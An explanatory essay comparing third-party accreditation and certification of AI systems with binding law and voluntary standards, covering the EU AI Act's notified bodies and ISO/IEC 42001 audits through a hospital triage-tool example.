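# Third-party accreditation of AI systems, compared with regulation and fixed standards

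## What accreditation is, and how it differs from a law, a standard and a certificate

Accreditation is a formal finding by a recognised authority that an outside assessor is competent and impartial in a stated kind of work. An assessor is any person or firm that audits, tests, inspects or certifies, such as a laboratory that tests blood samples, a firm that audits factories or, in the last few years, a firm that audits artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The practice is much older than AI, and its vocabulary began with the certification of manufactured goods. One of its main uses is in trade, where it gives buyers in one country a reason to trust test reports from another.

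Governments, researchers and the assessment industry now want to apply accreditation to AI. Whether that is worth doing depends on what it adds to laws, which set duties for the makers and users of AI, and to technical standards, in which experts write down good practice. Both can exist without accreditation. People confuse accreditation, laws, standards and certificates in everyday speech, so it helps to follow a single product through the whole process.

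Suppose a company sells hospitals a triage tool that reads each emergency patient's age, complaint and vital signs and proposes an urgency level from one (most urgent) to five. Staff see patients in that order, so if the tool rates a heart attack as a four, a patient who needs immediate care has to wait. The hospital's managers want to know whether the tool works before they buy it, and a regulator may want to know too.

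### One triage tool, four instruments

A law creates duties that the state can enforce. Under the EU's AI Act, according to Kuch and Kirmes in *AI Certification*, whoever operates a high-risk system must meet a list of requirements and prove it by a prescribed procedure. Both work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. If the triage tool is classed as high-risk, its maker has these duties whether or not any customer cares about them. Laws rarely set numerical limits, however. Kuch and Kirmes note that detailed requirements are mostly found in standards and seldom in national regulations, and a parliament seems unlikely to vote on how many heart attacks a triage tool may rank too low.

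A standard is a document that sets out established practice, written by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body. Standards are typically voluntary, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023) explains, but a law can make them binding. A standard for triage tools might specify which patient records to use in the test and which kinds of error the maker must report. The maker can follow the standard, ignore it, or falsely claim to follow it, and a hospital cannot tell which from the document alone.

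Somebody therefore has to check, and this checking is called conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The maker's own engineers can do it as the first party. The hospital can do it as a second party, meaning someone with a user's interest in the product. A firm that is independent of the maker and has no such interest can do it as a third party. A consultant who carries out an audit on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. The standard also lists regulators who enforce consumer protection law as examples of second parties, because they stand in for users.

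Certification is a third party's written statement that the triage tool meets the requirements. The certificate would record the outside firm, the version it assessed, the requirements that version met, and the date of the finding. ISO/IEC caution that such a statement does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

Accreditation concerns the firm that issued the certificate. ISO/IEC defines it as a third party's attestation that an assessor has formally demonstrated its competence, impartiality and consistent operation in specific activities. Accreditation affects how much weight the hospital should give the certificate, but it contains no information about the triage tool.

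ISO/IEC also distinguish impartiality from independence. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can be independent of the maker and still favour it, for example because the assessor hopes to be hired again. Accreditation is supposed to detect this bias. The definitions do not bar the maker from choosing and paying the assessor.

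A certifier does not have to be accredited unless a law or a customer requires it. Where neither does, a firm can issue certificates with nobody checking its work. ISO tells buyers that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. Kuch and Kirmes write that only accredited third parties may certify, citing the ISO/IEC vocabulary, but its definitions of certification and third-party activity contain no such condition. A hospital that sees a certificate may therefore overestimate what it shows until it asks who issued it and whether anyone had examined the issuer for this kind of work.

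### Two meanings of one word

PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a review commissioned by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes two common uses of "accreditation". The word can mean assessing whether a product or its provider meets a set of criteria, or assessing the competence and impartiality of whoever carries out such checks. The eleven schemes in the review include both kinds. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, approves certifiers and medical laboratories, while the LEED scheme approves buildings.

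British law uses "accredited" in the looser sense in the Online Safety Act. Under the Act, Ofcom can require certain online services to use "accredited technology", meaning technology that Ofcom, or a person it approves, has accredited as accurate enough at detecting terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. The accreditation applies to the tool itself. Health care uses the term in a similar way, and URAC, an American accreditor, approves health organisations directly, including their use of AI.

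Under UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification*, a company that passes an audit is certified, and only the certifier may call itself accredited. A body that called itself an accreditor but approved the triage tool directly would be doing a certifier's job, and the hospital would still have to ask who, if anyone, had checked that body. From here on, "accreditation" means the approval of assessors, and "direct accreditation" means the approval of an organisation or an AI system itself.

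### From the standard writer to the hospital

The chain begins with a committee that writes a standard. For the triage tool's maker, the relevant standard might be ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO publishes the standard but does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, so a company cannot accurately call itself "certified by ISO".

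Next, a firm that wants to certify companies against the standard applies to an accreditation body, which assesses certifiers. Most countries have a national one: UKAS in the United Kingdom, ANAB in the United States, DAkkS in Germany. An accreditation body's authority often comes from government, but ISO/IEC allow that it can also come from contracts, the owners of a certification scheme or acceptance in the market.

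The resulting accreditation covers only a scope, meaning a list of specific activities, which UKAS publishes for each body it accredits. UKAS gives the example of a laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens, which may not be accredited to test other samples for the same antigens, or saliva for other antigens. By the same reasoning, a firm's accreditation to audit AI management systems does not show that it can measure how often a triage tool misses a heart attack.

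The accredited firm then examines the maker. ISO/IEC break this work into functions:

1. The assessor selects material to look at, for instance a sample of the maker's records of software updates.
2. It determines the facts by testing, inspecting or auditing.
3. Someone reviews whether the evidence is adequate for the purpose.
4. Someone decides whether the maker has met the requirements.
5. The assessor issues the statement, which in this case is the certificate.

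The assessor then repeats these checks systematically to keep the certificate valid, a process called surveillance. The assessor can suspend all or part of the certificate's scope, or withdraw the certificate, if the maker no longer meets the requirements. The maker can also request suspension or withdrawal, so a suspended or withdrawn certificate does not always indicate a failure.

The maker can now include the certificate in its tenders, and a careful hospital or regulator will look it up. UKAS runs a free database, CertCheck, with more than 300,000 management system certificates from certifiers it has accredited, and CertSearch does the same job across countries. The lookup is the only step that the person relying on the certificate performs, and a buyer who skips it has only the maker's copy to go on.

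### The standards for the checkers

Each link above the maker has its own rulebook, mostly in the ISO/IEC 17000 series.

- **ISO/IEC 17000** is the vocabulary from which the definitions above come.
- **ISO/IEC 17011** sets requirements for accreditation bodies on competence, consistent operation and impartiality, as ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011* summarises it.
- **ISO/IEC 17021-1** applies to firms that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems.
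- **ISO/IEC 17065** applies to firms that certify products, processes and services. A new edition is close: DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published the final draft in August and took comments until 28 October.
- **ISO/IEC 17025** applies to testing and calibration laboratories.

Of these, only ISO/IEC 42006 was written with AI in mind. Kuch and Kirmes argue that this is not a defect, because the series is abstract enough to cover complex products and assessors already use it for medical electronics. They think the missing pieces are lower-level ones, namely certification schemes for particular sectors and technologies and agreed methods for testing datasets and models.

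### Recognition across borders

A hospital in Rotterdam may receive a certificate from a firm that UKAS accredited in Britain. Under the accreditation slogan "accredited once, accepted everywhere", the hospital should accept it, and accreditation bodies inspect one another to support that principle. SECO's *The accreditation network*, an account from the Swiss government's economics department, describes three tiers, with national bodies at the base, regional groups such as the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) above them, and a global organisation on top. Members of each regional group evaluate one another, and those that pass sign an agreement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The global body checks that the regional groups evaluate their members to the same level.

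According to UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network*, a team of more than ten evaluators from several countries reviews UKAS against ISO/IEC 17011 every four years and spends at least a week on site. UKAS last passed in November 2024, and the next review is due in November 2028. The evaluators are peers, however. National bodies have a reason to be strict with each other because they all benefit from the network's credibility, but they also share an interest in avoiding scandal, which might not encourage strictness.

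The top tier of accreditation changed on 1 January 2026, when Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which covered laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which covered certification. It also replaced their two recognition arrangements with one. In *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), Global ACI promised that accreditations under the old arrangements would still be recognised and that regional evaluations would continue as before. European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition* reports that 126 accreditation bodies were full members in January 2026 and lists eleven scopes, each tied to a standard, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers.

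Global ACI, the product of the merger of IAF and ILAC, has designed a new mark to replace their old ones, but it has to register the mark country by country. Its members worried that a staggered launch would confuse buyers and put some certifiers at a disadvantage. UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* reports that the members agreed in Prague in April to pause the introduction and reconsider it in October. The old marks remain valid in the meantime, and UKAS expects that documents already carrying them can stay in use for a further three to five years.

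"Everywhere" also needs qualifying, because recognition is granted scope by scope. When the Vietnamese accreditation body VACI joined the old IAF arrangement in December 2025, IAF (2025) recognised it for product and management system certification, but only for a list of individual standards that did not include ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers do not seem to rely on the slogan either. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) announced in March that ANAB had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, work for which it already held accreditation from UKAS and from RvA in the Netherlands. One accreditation would be enough if every market accepted it, so presumably some buyers still care which national body accredited the certifier.

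### The organisation, the product and the tester

An assessor of AI systems can examine different things, and a certificate for one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A certificate can cover an organisation. A management system standard sets out how the organisation should run its processes, including who is responsible for risks, how staff handle complaints and what happens before an update is released. An auditor working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 could certify that the triage tool's maker does all this well without testing the tool on any patient records.

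A certificate can also cover the product itself. In principle, according to Kuch and Kirmes, a laboratory can test the dataset and the model under ISO/IEC 17025, inspectors can examine the software, and a certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 can combine the results into a certificate for the whole system, with surveillance afterwards. For complex models such as deep neural networks, they concede that assessors have to work indirectly, by looking at the maker's management and monitoring the system in use, because nobody has agreed on objective measures of bias or on the threshold at which a model counts as robust. They call AI management system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for such models. These certificates cover the company's procedures rather than the tool, which is what the hospital most wants to know about.

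Accreditation is one way to vouch for a tester. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three: certifying the individuals who assess AI, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. (Assurance means justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone has examined.) The government chose to start with the individuals. It judged that the market was not yet mature enough for the other two to deliver their full benefits, and that accredited firms had few standards to certify against, all limited in scope. UKAS was then still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

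Assessing an organisation is different from assessing a product, and BSI now sells separate services for each. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, it offers ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the organisation, an assessment of how a maker manages the risks of a particular product, and performance tests for applications built on large language models, which measure things such as the correctness of answers. A maker could pass any one of these and truthfully advertise itself as independently assessed.

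### What the hospital still does not know

The hospital cannot infer that the triage tool will rank the hospital's patients correctly, even if the tool's maker complies with the law and follows the relevant standard, and an accredited firm has certified both the company and the tool. They may be older than the patients in the test records, or describe their symptoms in another language. Nurses may rely on the score more than the testers assumed, or ignore it.

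The gap comes from what certification checks. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from a UK government unit on data ethics, separates compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, an open-ended examination of how the system works and what harm it could do. It places certification and accreditation in the compliance group. Compliance methods give consistent results that strangers can compare, but CDEI accepts that they are less suited to the particulars of one setting. To assess those, the hospital needs something like an impact assessment or a trial on its own wards, and CDEI does not think this work strictly requires an independent party.

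The four instruments also leave some problems unsolved. A certifier takes the requirements as given, so if the standard allows too many missed heart attacks, a dangerous tool can pass a flawless audit. A certificate covers one version of a tool, and the maker may release a new one the next month. A certificate also carries no legal guarantee by itself, so it does not settle who pays when a patient is harmed.

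### Four claims for accreditation

Advocates of accreditation credit it with advantages that laws and fixed standards lack on their own, the most basic being assurance from outside. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) bases its whole framework on third parties to prevent conflicts of interest and make the process credible. Its success depends on outsiders being independent of the company that pays them and being able to measure something about an AI system that matters to the people it affects.

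Kuch and Kirmes think it may make sense to develop certification schemes within each economic sector, so that they take account of the rules and practices there. A triage tool and a credit-scoring tool would then face different checks. Whether such schemes do better than general ones is an open question.

Accreditation also involves continuing checks. A law or a standard can stay unchanged for years, but an accredited certifier has to return and check again. UKAS's *The role of accreditation in ethical AI governance and innovation* presents accreditation as part of a framework that adapts quickly to new technology, though UKAS gets its income from accreditation. Parties with less of a stake are less positive. PUBLIC found third-party schemes less adaptable in fast-moving markets, because they involve many parties and specific rules, and the UK government called the certification of assurance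 processes static. It is unclear whether an assessment can stay valid while the system it covers keeps changing.

Advocates say that accreditation can work alongside laws and codes of practice. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of audit systems in other fields, found accreditation widespread where the audited party chooses its own auditor, and argued that it does not exclude regulatory oversight. That seems right, but it is harder to decide whether a regulator or court should treat an accredited certificate as one piece of evidence among others or presume from it that the maker has done its duty.

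## The case for binding law, with private assessors working under it

A parliament can decide in advance, by statute, how much weight a certificate carries. Under this approach, private assessors are useful as long as they work for a legal regime and do not replace it.

Supporters of binding law argue that voluntary schemes attract makers who expect to pass or whose customers insist on assessment. The maker of a poor triage tool can stay away, and a hospital that buys on price may never notice. Only a legislature can require that maker to take part, fine it for refusing and order its product off the market. Supporters also want elected politicians to decide questions about other people's safety and rights, such as how many missed heart attacks are tolerable or whether the police may scan the faces in a crowd. Voters can remove politicians who decide badly, but they can't remove a standards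 committee or an audit firm. On this view, private assessors should supply labour and expertise, while the state decides what they check and what happens when a product fails.

Illinois has its own audit law, but the fullest version of this idea is the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It extends a system the EU already used for goods such as toys and lifts. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that private bodies in this system check products under the supervision of a national accreditation body, which operates as a non-profit public authority. All four authors work for DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, so they have a professional stake in outside assessment, but they are quite critical of how the Act arranges it.

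### Which makers may assess themselves

The Act bans some uses of AI and requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems. Most systems fall into neither group and can go on sale without an assessment. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must already be checked by an outside assessor under EU product law, as many medical devices must. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and some other areas. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

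The type of system then determines who assesses it. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, sets out the rules, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (employment, education and others) | The maker alone | 2 December 2027 |
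| Biometrics, where the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker, or a notified body if the maker prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the maker applied only part of them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under listed EU product laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law calls for, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

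The first row covers seven of the eight areas on the Annex III list, so for most listed uses no outsider has to examine the system before sale. The maker of a tool that screens job applicants, for example, checks its own quality management system and technical documentation under Annex VI. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the maker does this once, without the later surveillance a notified body would carry out. The Commission can move these systems to outside assessment, but it has to consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

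Who assesses the triage tool depends on its legal classification, even though the patients and the possible errors are the same either way. If Annex III is the only reason the tool counts as high-risk, its maker assesses it without an outside body. If it is also a medical device that needs an outside check, the Omnibus requires the maker to follow the medical device procedure, in which a notified body examines the tool.

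Biometrics is the only listed area where the Act can require outside assessment by a notified body, and whether it does depends on the state of the standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A face recognition company that has applied such standards in full may assess itself. If they do not exist, or the company has applied only some of them, it needs a notified body. Common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute for missing standards, have much the same effect. Outside assessment therefore stops being compulsory once standards exist and a company applies them in full, which is an odd result for people who value the Act for its independent checks. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority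 takes the place of the private notified body.

Jacobs and colleagues found another gap in the rules for products. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, including some custom software that informs life-or-death treatment decisions. Because the Act's definition of high risk depends on whether the product needs an outside assessor, AI used as a safety component in these devices falls outside the high-risk class, and its maker has none of the duties that apply to that class.

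### What a notified body does

A notified body is an assessor designated by an EU member state to work under EU law. Under the procedure in *Annex VII*, also on the European Commission's website, the maker (the Act says "provider") applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. The declaration makes it harder to shop around for a lenient verdict.

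The notified body first examines the quality management system, meaning the maker's procedures for designing, developing and testing its AI. It then examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the maker's tests do not satisfy it. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for the request.

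A system that passes gets a certificate. If it fails, the notified body must refuse and explain why in detail. If the fault lies in the training data, the maker must retrain the system before reapplying. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products, and the maker can extend them after a reassessment. The notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI again. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the maker does not correct it by a set deadline, the notified body suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

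Jacobs and colleagues argue that an assessor needs to look at both the organisation and the system. A one-time test reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so the assessor also needs to check how the maker handles unexpected behaviour. An audit of procedures alone can miss a bad product, as happened when a notified body approved the quality system of PIP, a French company whose breast implants contained industrial silicone. The original Act did not guarantee both checks for AI in products, because some product laws require no audit of the maker's organisation. The Commission's first proposal for the Omnibus added the audit but dropped the checks on the system itself, which Jacobs and colleagues thought would merely replace one gap with the opposite one. The final Omnibus includes both.

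### How a firm becomes a notified body

A firm applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. According to the European Commission's *Article 28*, each member state needs at least one such authority but can let its national accreditation body assess and monitor applicants. The officials who decide on an application cannot be the people who assessed it, and the authority may not sell the kind of services that notified bodies sell.

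The European Commission's *Article 29* requires the applicant to describe the work for which it claims competence and to include an accreditation certificate "where one exists". A firm without one can submit other documents to show that it meets the requirements. In that case the notifying authority must send evidence of the firm's competence to the Commission and the other member states, under *Article 30*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Accreditation is therefore the usual proof of competence, but a firm can be designated without it, and an accredited firm has no powers under the Act until a member state designates it and notifies the other member states.

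European Accreditation recommends that assessors be accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for work under Annex VII, because the Annex VII procedure covers a product's technical documentation as well as an audit of management. The recommendation is not binding, but Jacobs and colleagues agree with it.

Designation, like accreditation, has a limited scope, and the Omnibus provides a list of codes to define it. Some codes stand for a field, such as emotion recognition or a particular product law, and others for a technology, such as machine learning on images, generative AI or AI agents. Combining the two kinds is meant to stop a firm that understands lifts from certifying the language model inside one without showing that it also understands language models.

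The Omnibus ties assessors even more closely to the state for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these systems directly, with some exceptions such as AI in regulated products. If one of them needs an outside assessment before sale, the maker applies to the Commission, which gives the job to a notified body that acts "on behalf of the Commission". The Commission can withdraw the work immediately if the notified body does it badly. This seems to take the choice of assessor away from the maker, though the maker still pays the notified body directly.

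### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

Notified bodies assess AI systems, and the Act has a separate regime for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Only the Commission enforces that regime, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter, published in 2025, covers the most capable models, those that may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The evaluators do not have to be accredited or designated.

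A signatory also gets less from the Code than the maker of a high-risk system gets from a harmonised standard. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, although companies may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. For the most capable models, the EU therefore relies on a voluntary document and on evaluators whom the companies themselves recruit. Supporters of binding law can reasonably call this part of the regime unfinished.

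### The state of the regime in late 2026

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in products. The Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because, according to its preamble, standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

The postponement will have effects after 2027 because a maker that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The extra 16 months for Annex III systems therefore give makers more time to put products on the market that may stay outside these rules for years.

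Standards for the Act are behind schedule. The first draft of a harmonised standard, prEN 18286, came out on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS. It describes how a maker should run its quality management system to satisfy the Act. It gives no presumption of conformity until the standards bodies adopt it and the Official Journal cites it. In July 2026 the EU's legislators still described the standards as delayed. Governments were also late to set up their national authorities, which they have organised differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act, Cyprus gave a single commissioner the jobs of approving assessors and policing the market, while Finland adopted a decentralised model.

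BSI wants to certify AI systems under the Act but is still seeking the designation it needs to do so. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had given it temporary accreditation to assess three kinds of biometric system: those that identify people at a distance, those that infer emotions, and those that sort people by physical or behavioural traits. In October it launched an assessment that follows the Annex VII procedure, including a review of datasets and model capabilities where they apply. Biometric Update reported that the service is a pilot and that BSI can only help makers prepare until it is designated. A face recognition company could therefore complete the assessment today and still lack the certificate that the Act demands. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced Dutch accreditation for the same three kinds of system in March, and neither firm had announced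 a designation by October.

There are therefore probably no notified bodies under the Act, or almost none. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation could not begin until the EU and its member states had adopted further implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027.

### Late standards and scarce assessors

Critics can use this record to argue that a law which relies on standards and assessors cannot work well until there are enough of both. If the duties start before the assessors are ready, makers who want to comply have nobody to certify them. If the legislature delays the duties, as the EU has chosen to do, the law protects nobody in the meantime.

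Team-NB has made the practical version of the argument for some time. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*, a regulatory news column, that the association had warned the Commission that a shortage of assessors could seriously hinder the Act. Responding to the political deal on the Omnibus, Team-NB complained that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. It calculated that even with the new date, less than two years would remain both to designate notified bodies and to assess the medical devices that contain AI. It also expected the lack of harmonised standards to make each assessment more complex, and it predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline. Team-NB has an interest here, since its members would earn fees from this work and would like quick designations. But its forecast deserves weight because those members have already been through a similar designation process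 under the EU's medical device rules.

The Act's defenders reply, in part, that legislators have begun to deal with the shortage. Under the Omnibus, a firm that seeks designation under both the Act and a product law can make a single application, where the product law provides for one. Notified bodies already working under the product laws can also assess AI before they are designated under the Act, if their earlier approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

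The interim power may end too soon, however. The preamble describes it as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for products begin. The article sets only the deadline for applying, so a notified body with a pending application may be able to continue, but the text is not entirely clear.

Defenders can also point out that the Act needs fewer assessors than the objection implies, because the makers of most Annex III systems assess their own products. But this is an awkward defence for anyone who wanted binding law in order to get independent checks. Those makers still have legal duties, backed by a public authority that can investigate after something goes wrong.

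Voluntary schemes need the same standards and competent people as the Act does. Repealing the Act would not supply the agreed measures of bias and robustness that Kuch and Kirmes found missing. The shortage is therefore more a reason to doubt the timetable than to prefer private schemes. The postponement was at least a public decision, made by an elected parliament and national governments that gave their reasons and can be held to account for them.

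A shortage of certifiers has more serious consequences under binding law, though. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that cannot find a certifier can still sell its product without a certificate. Under the Act, a company with a new emotion recognition system for private customers will have no ordinary way to sell it lawfully in the EU if, on 2 December 2027, harmonised standards and common specifications for biometrics are still missing and no member state has designated a notified body.

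## The case for voluntary standards and accredited certification

A voluntary scheme can start as soon as a standard exists and a few certifiers know how to audit against it. This is much of its appeal to people who doubt that governments can regulate AI at a sensible speed.

BSI, which both writes standards and sells certification, makes the general case in *Policy precision*, a guide for officials. It argues that standards and accreditation can replace or simplify some regulation, at lower cost to governments and companies. BSI accepts that regulation is often the right first step where the public interest is at stake, but objects that laws are expensive to write and enforce, and slow if a legislature has to act. It suggests that companies could regulate themselves against a standard, a government could set broad requirements and let the market work out how to meet them, or a regulator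 could give credit to companies with a long record of compliance. Only self-regulation does without law altogether, so BSI's position is milder than a call to replace law with standards.

Supporters also point out that companies in any country can use the same standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, comes from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 national standards bodies vote in the committee and more than 800 experts work on its projects. Europe's standards organisations have adopted the 2023 text (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2026). But the AI Act is getting its own quality management standard, so a maker with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will probably have to show more than that in Europe.

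A system of certifiers already exists. In January 2025, IAF (2025) counted 2,335 certifiers and more than 2.55 million certificates in its database, covering management systems of every kind. Over 1.4 million of the certificates were added within a year, while certifiers were adjusting to a new IAF rule on uploading them, so the growth is weak evidence of rising demand. IAF also uses the database to fight counterfeits, and there would be little reason to forge certificates that buyers ignored. The total is decent evidence that buyers ask for certificates, but it doesn't show whether certified companies perform better.

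### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), sets requirements for building, running and continually improving an AI management system. Organisations of any size that develop, supply or use AI can apply the standard, so both the hospital that uses the triage tool and the company that makes it could seek a certificate.

The maker of the triage tool would have to adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible for it. It would assess the risks of its systems, such as ranking a heart attack too low, and their effects on patients. It would choose controls for those risks, train its staff, keep records, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The standard has an annex of possible controls, and the maker records which ones it applies in a "statement of applicability". This statement defines the scope of the certificate.

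### From application to certificate

India's accreditation body, NABCB, examines certifiers using a published checklist that reproduces most of the rules for these audits, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Under these rules, the maker first applies, stating which activities and sites the certificate should cover, and must disclose whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certifier checks that its staff include people who understand this kind of AI, calculates how long the audit needs and proposes a team. The maker can object to a team member for a valid reason.

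Before the audit, the maker must say whether it will withhold confidential material such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

Stage 1 is mostly a review of documents. The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the design of the management system, and judge whether the maker is ready for stage 2. The certifier reviews their report before letting stage 2 begin. The maker may get time between the stages to fix problems.

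Stage 2 normally takes place on site, although the certifier can do some of it remotely if it has analysed the risks. The auditors interview staff, watch processes and sample records to find out whether the maker follows its own policies and whether the system works. If one policy requires a clinician to approve every update to the triage tool, the auditors might pick several updates and ask to see the approvals. At the closing meeting they have to tell the maker that they saw only a sample, which leaves some uncertainty.

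The auditors record each failure against a specific requirement, but they may not recommend a solution. If the failure is major, the certifier must verify the correction before granting a certificate, and if it can't do that within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor failure, it only needs to accept the maker's plan for correcting it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between.

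### Why a certified company can sell a poor model

The certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The maker may not put the certification mark on the triage tool or its packaging. Under the rules, the audit is not a legal compliance audit.

These limits reflect what the auditors examine. Among other things, they check that the maker has used its risk assessment to identify the controls it needs, and that its management system achieves its objectives. The maker might decide that missing one heart attack in ten is acceptable, document its reasons and carefully monitor the rate. An auditor could challenge a careless risk assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of missed heart attacks. The maker could get its certificate and go on selling a tool that most emergency doctors would refuse to use.

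Defenders of the standard don't dispute this. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) describes how a product certifier could build the management certificate into a wider scheme for certifying an AI product, and so avoid checking the same things twice. That seems the best use for the certificate, but somebody still has to write the product scheme.

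### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for certifiers

Many of the rules that ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, concern auditors' qualifications. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, though the rule can also be read as requiring the AI year in addition to the four. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and a record of earlier management system audits. The audit team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

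One year is not much experience for someone who will judge the risk assessment of a company that builds advanced models. The rules soften this by requiring the audit team to cover the client's technical field collectively and by letting technical experts advise. Experienced lead auditors are also scarce. For up to two years after 2025, a lead auditor can count three information security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Some such exception was unavoidable because hardly anyone could have led audits against a new standard, but the lead auditors behind early certificates may have gained their experience in a neighbouring field.

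ISO/IEC 42006 also tightens the rules on conflicts of interest. The general rulebook already stops certifiers from selling management system consultancy. For ISO/IEC 42001 clients, the ban explicitly includes advice on information security, data protection and risk management, and a certifier may not carry out an internal audit under the name of an "inspection". The certifier may not outsource the certification audit. It must have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, which covers failures in certification but not harm from the AI product.

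### How many certifiers hold accreditation

Nobody seems to have published a total for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, or for the certifiers accredited to issue them. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* announces the end of the pilot programme and points readers to an online list. Individual announcements give a lower bound. In September 2025, UKAS named seven certifiers that were close to accreditation and said that twelve more were applying. Its staff were observing their audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

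At least four of the seven have since gained accreditation. BSI (2025) announced the first UKAS accreditation in November. ISOQAR had followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has announced its own. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) listed TUV UK in June. Outside the UK, ANAB has accredited DQS as well as BSI, and Italy's accreditation body has accredited the certifier behind Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026). That makes at least six accredited certifiers, and probably many more.

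In its press release, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits. BSI had a commercial interest in saying so, having just gained the accreditation its rivals lacked, but the concern is reasonable where no law or customer insists on accreditation. BSI also reported that 26% of business leaders in its survey said their organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, though aligning with a standard commits a company to much less than an audit does.

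### Why the UK started with individuals

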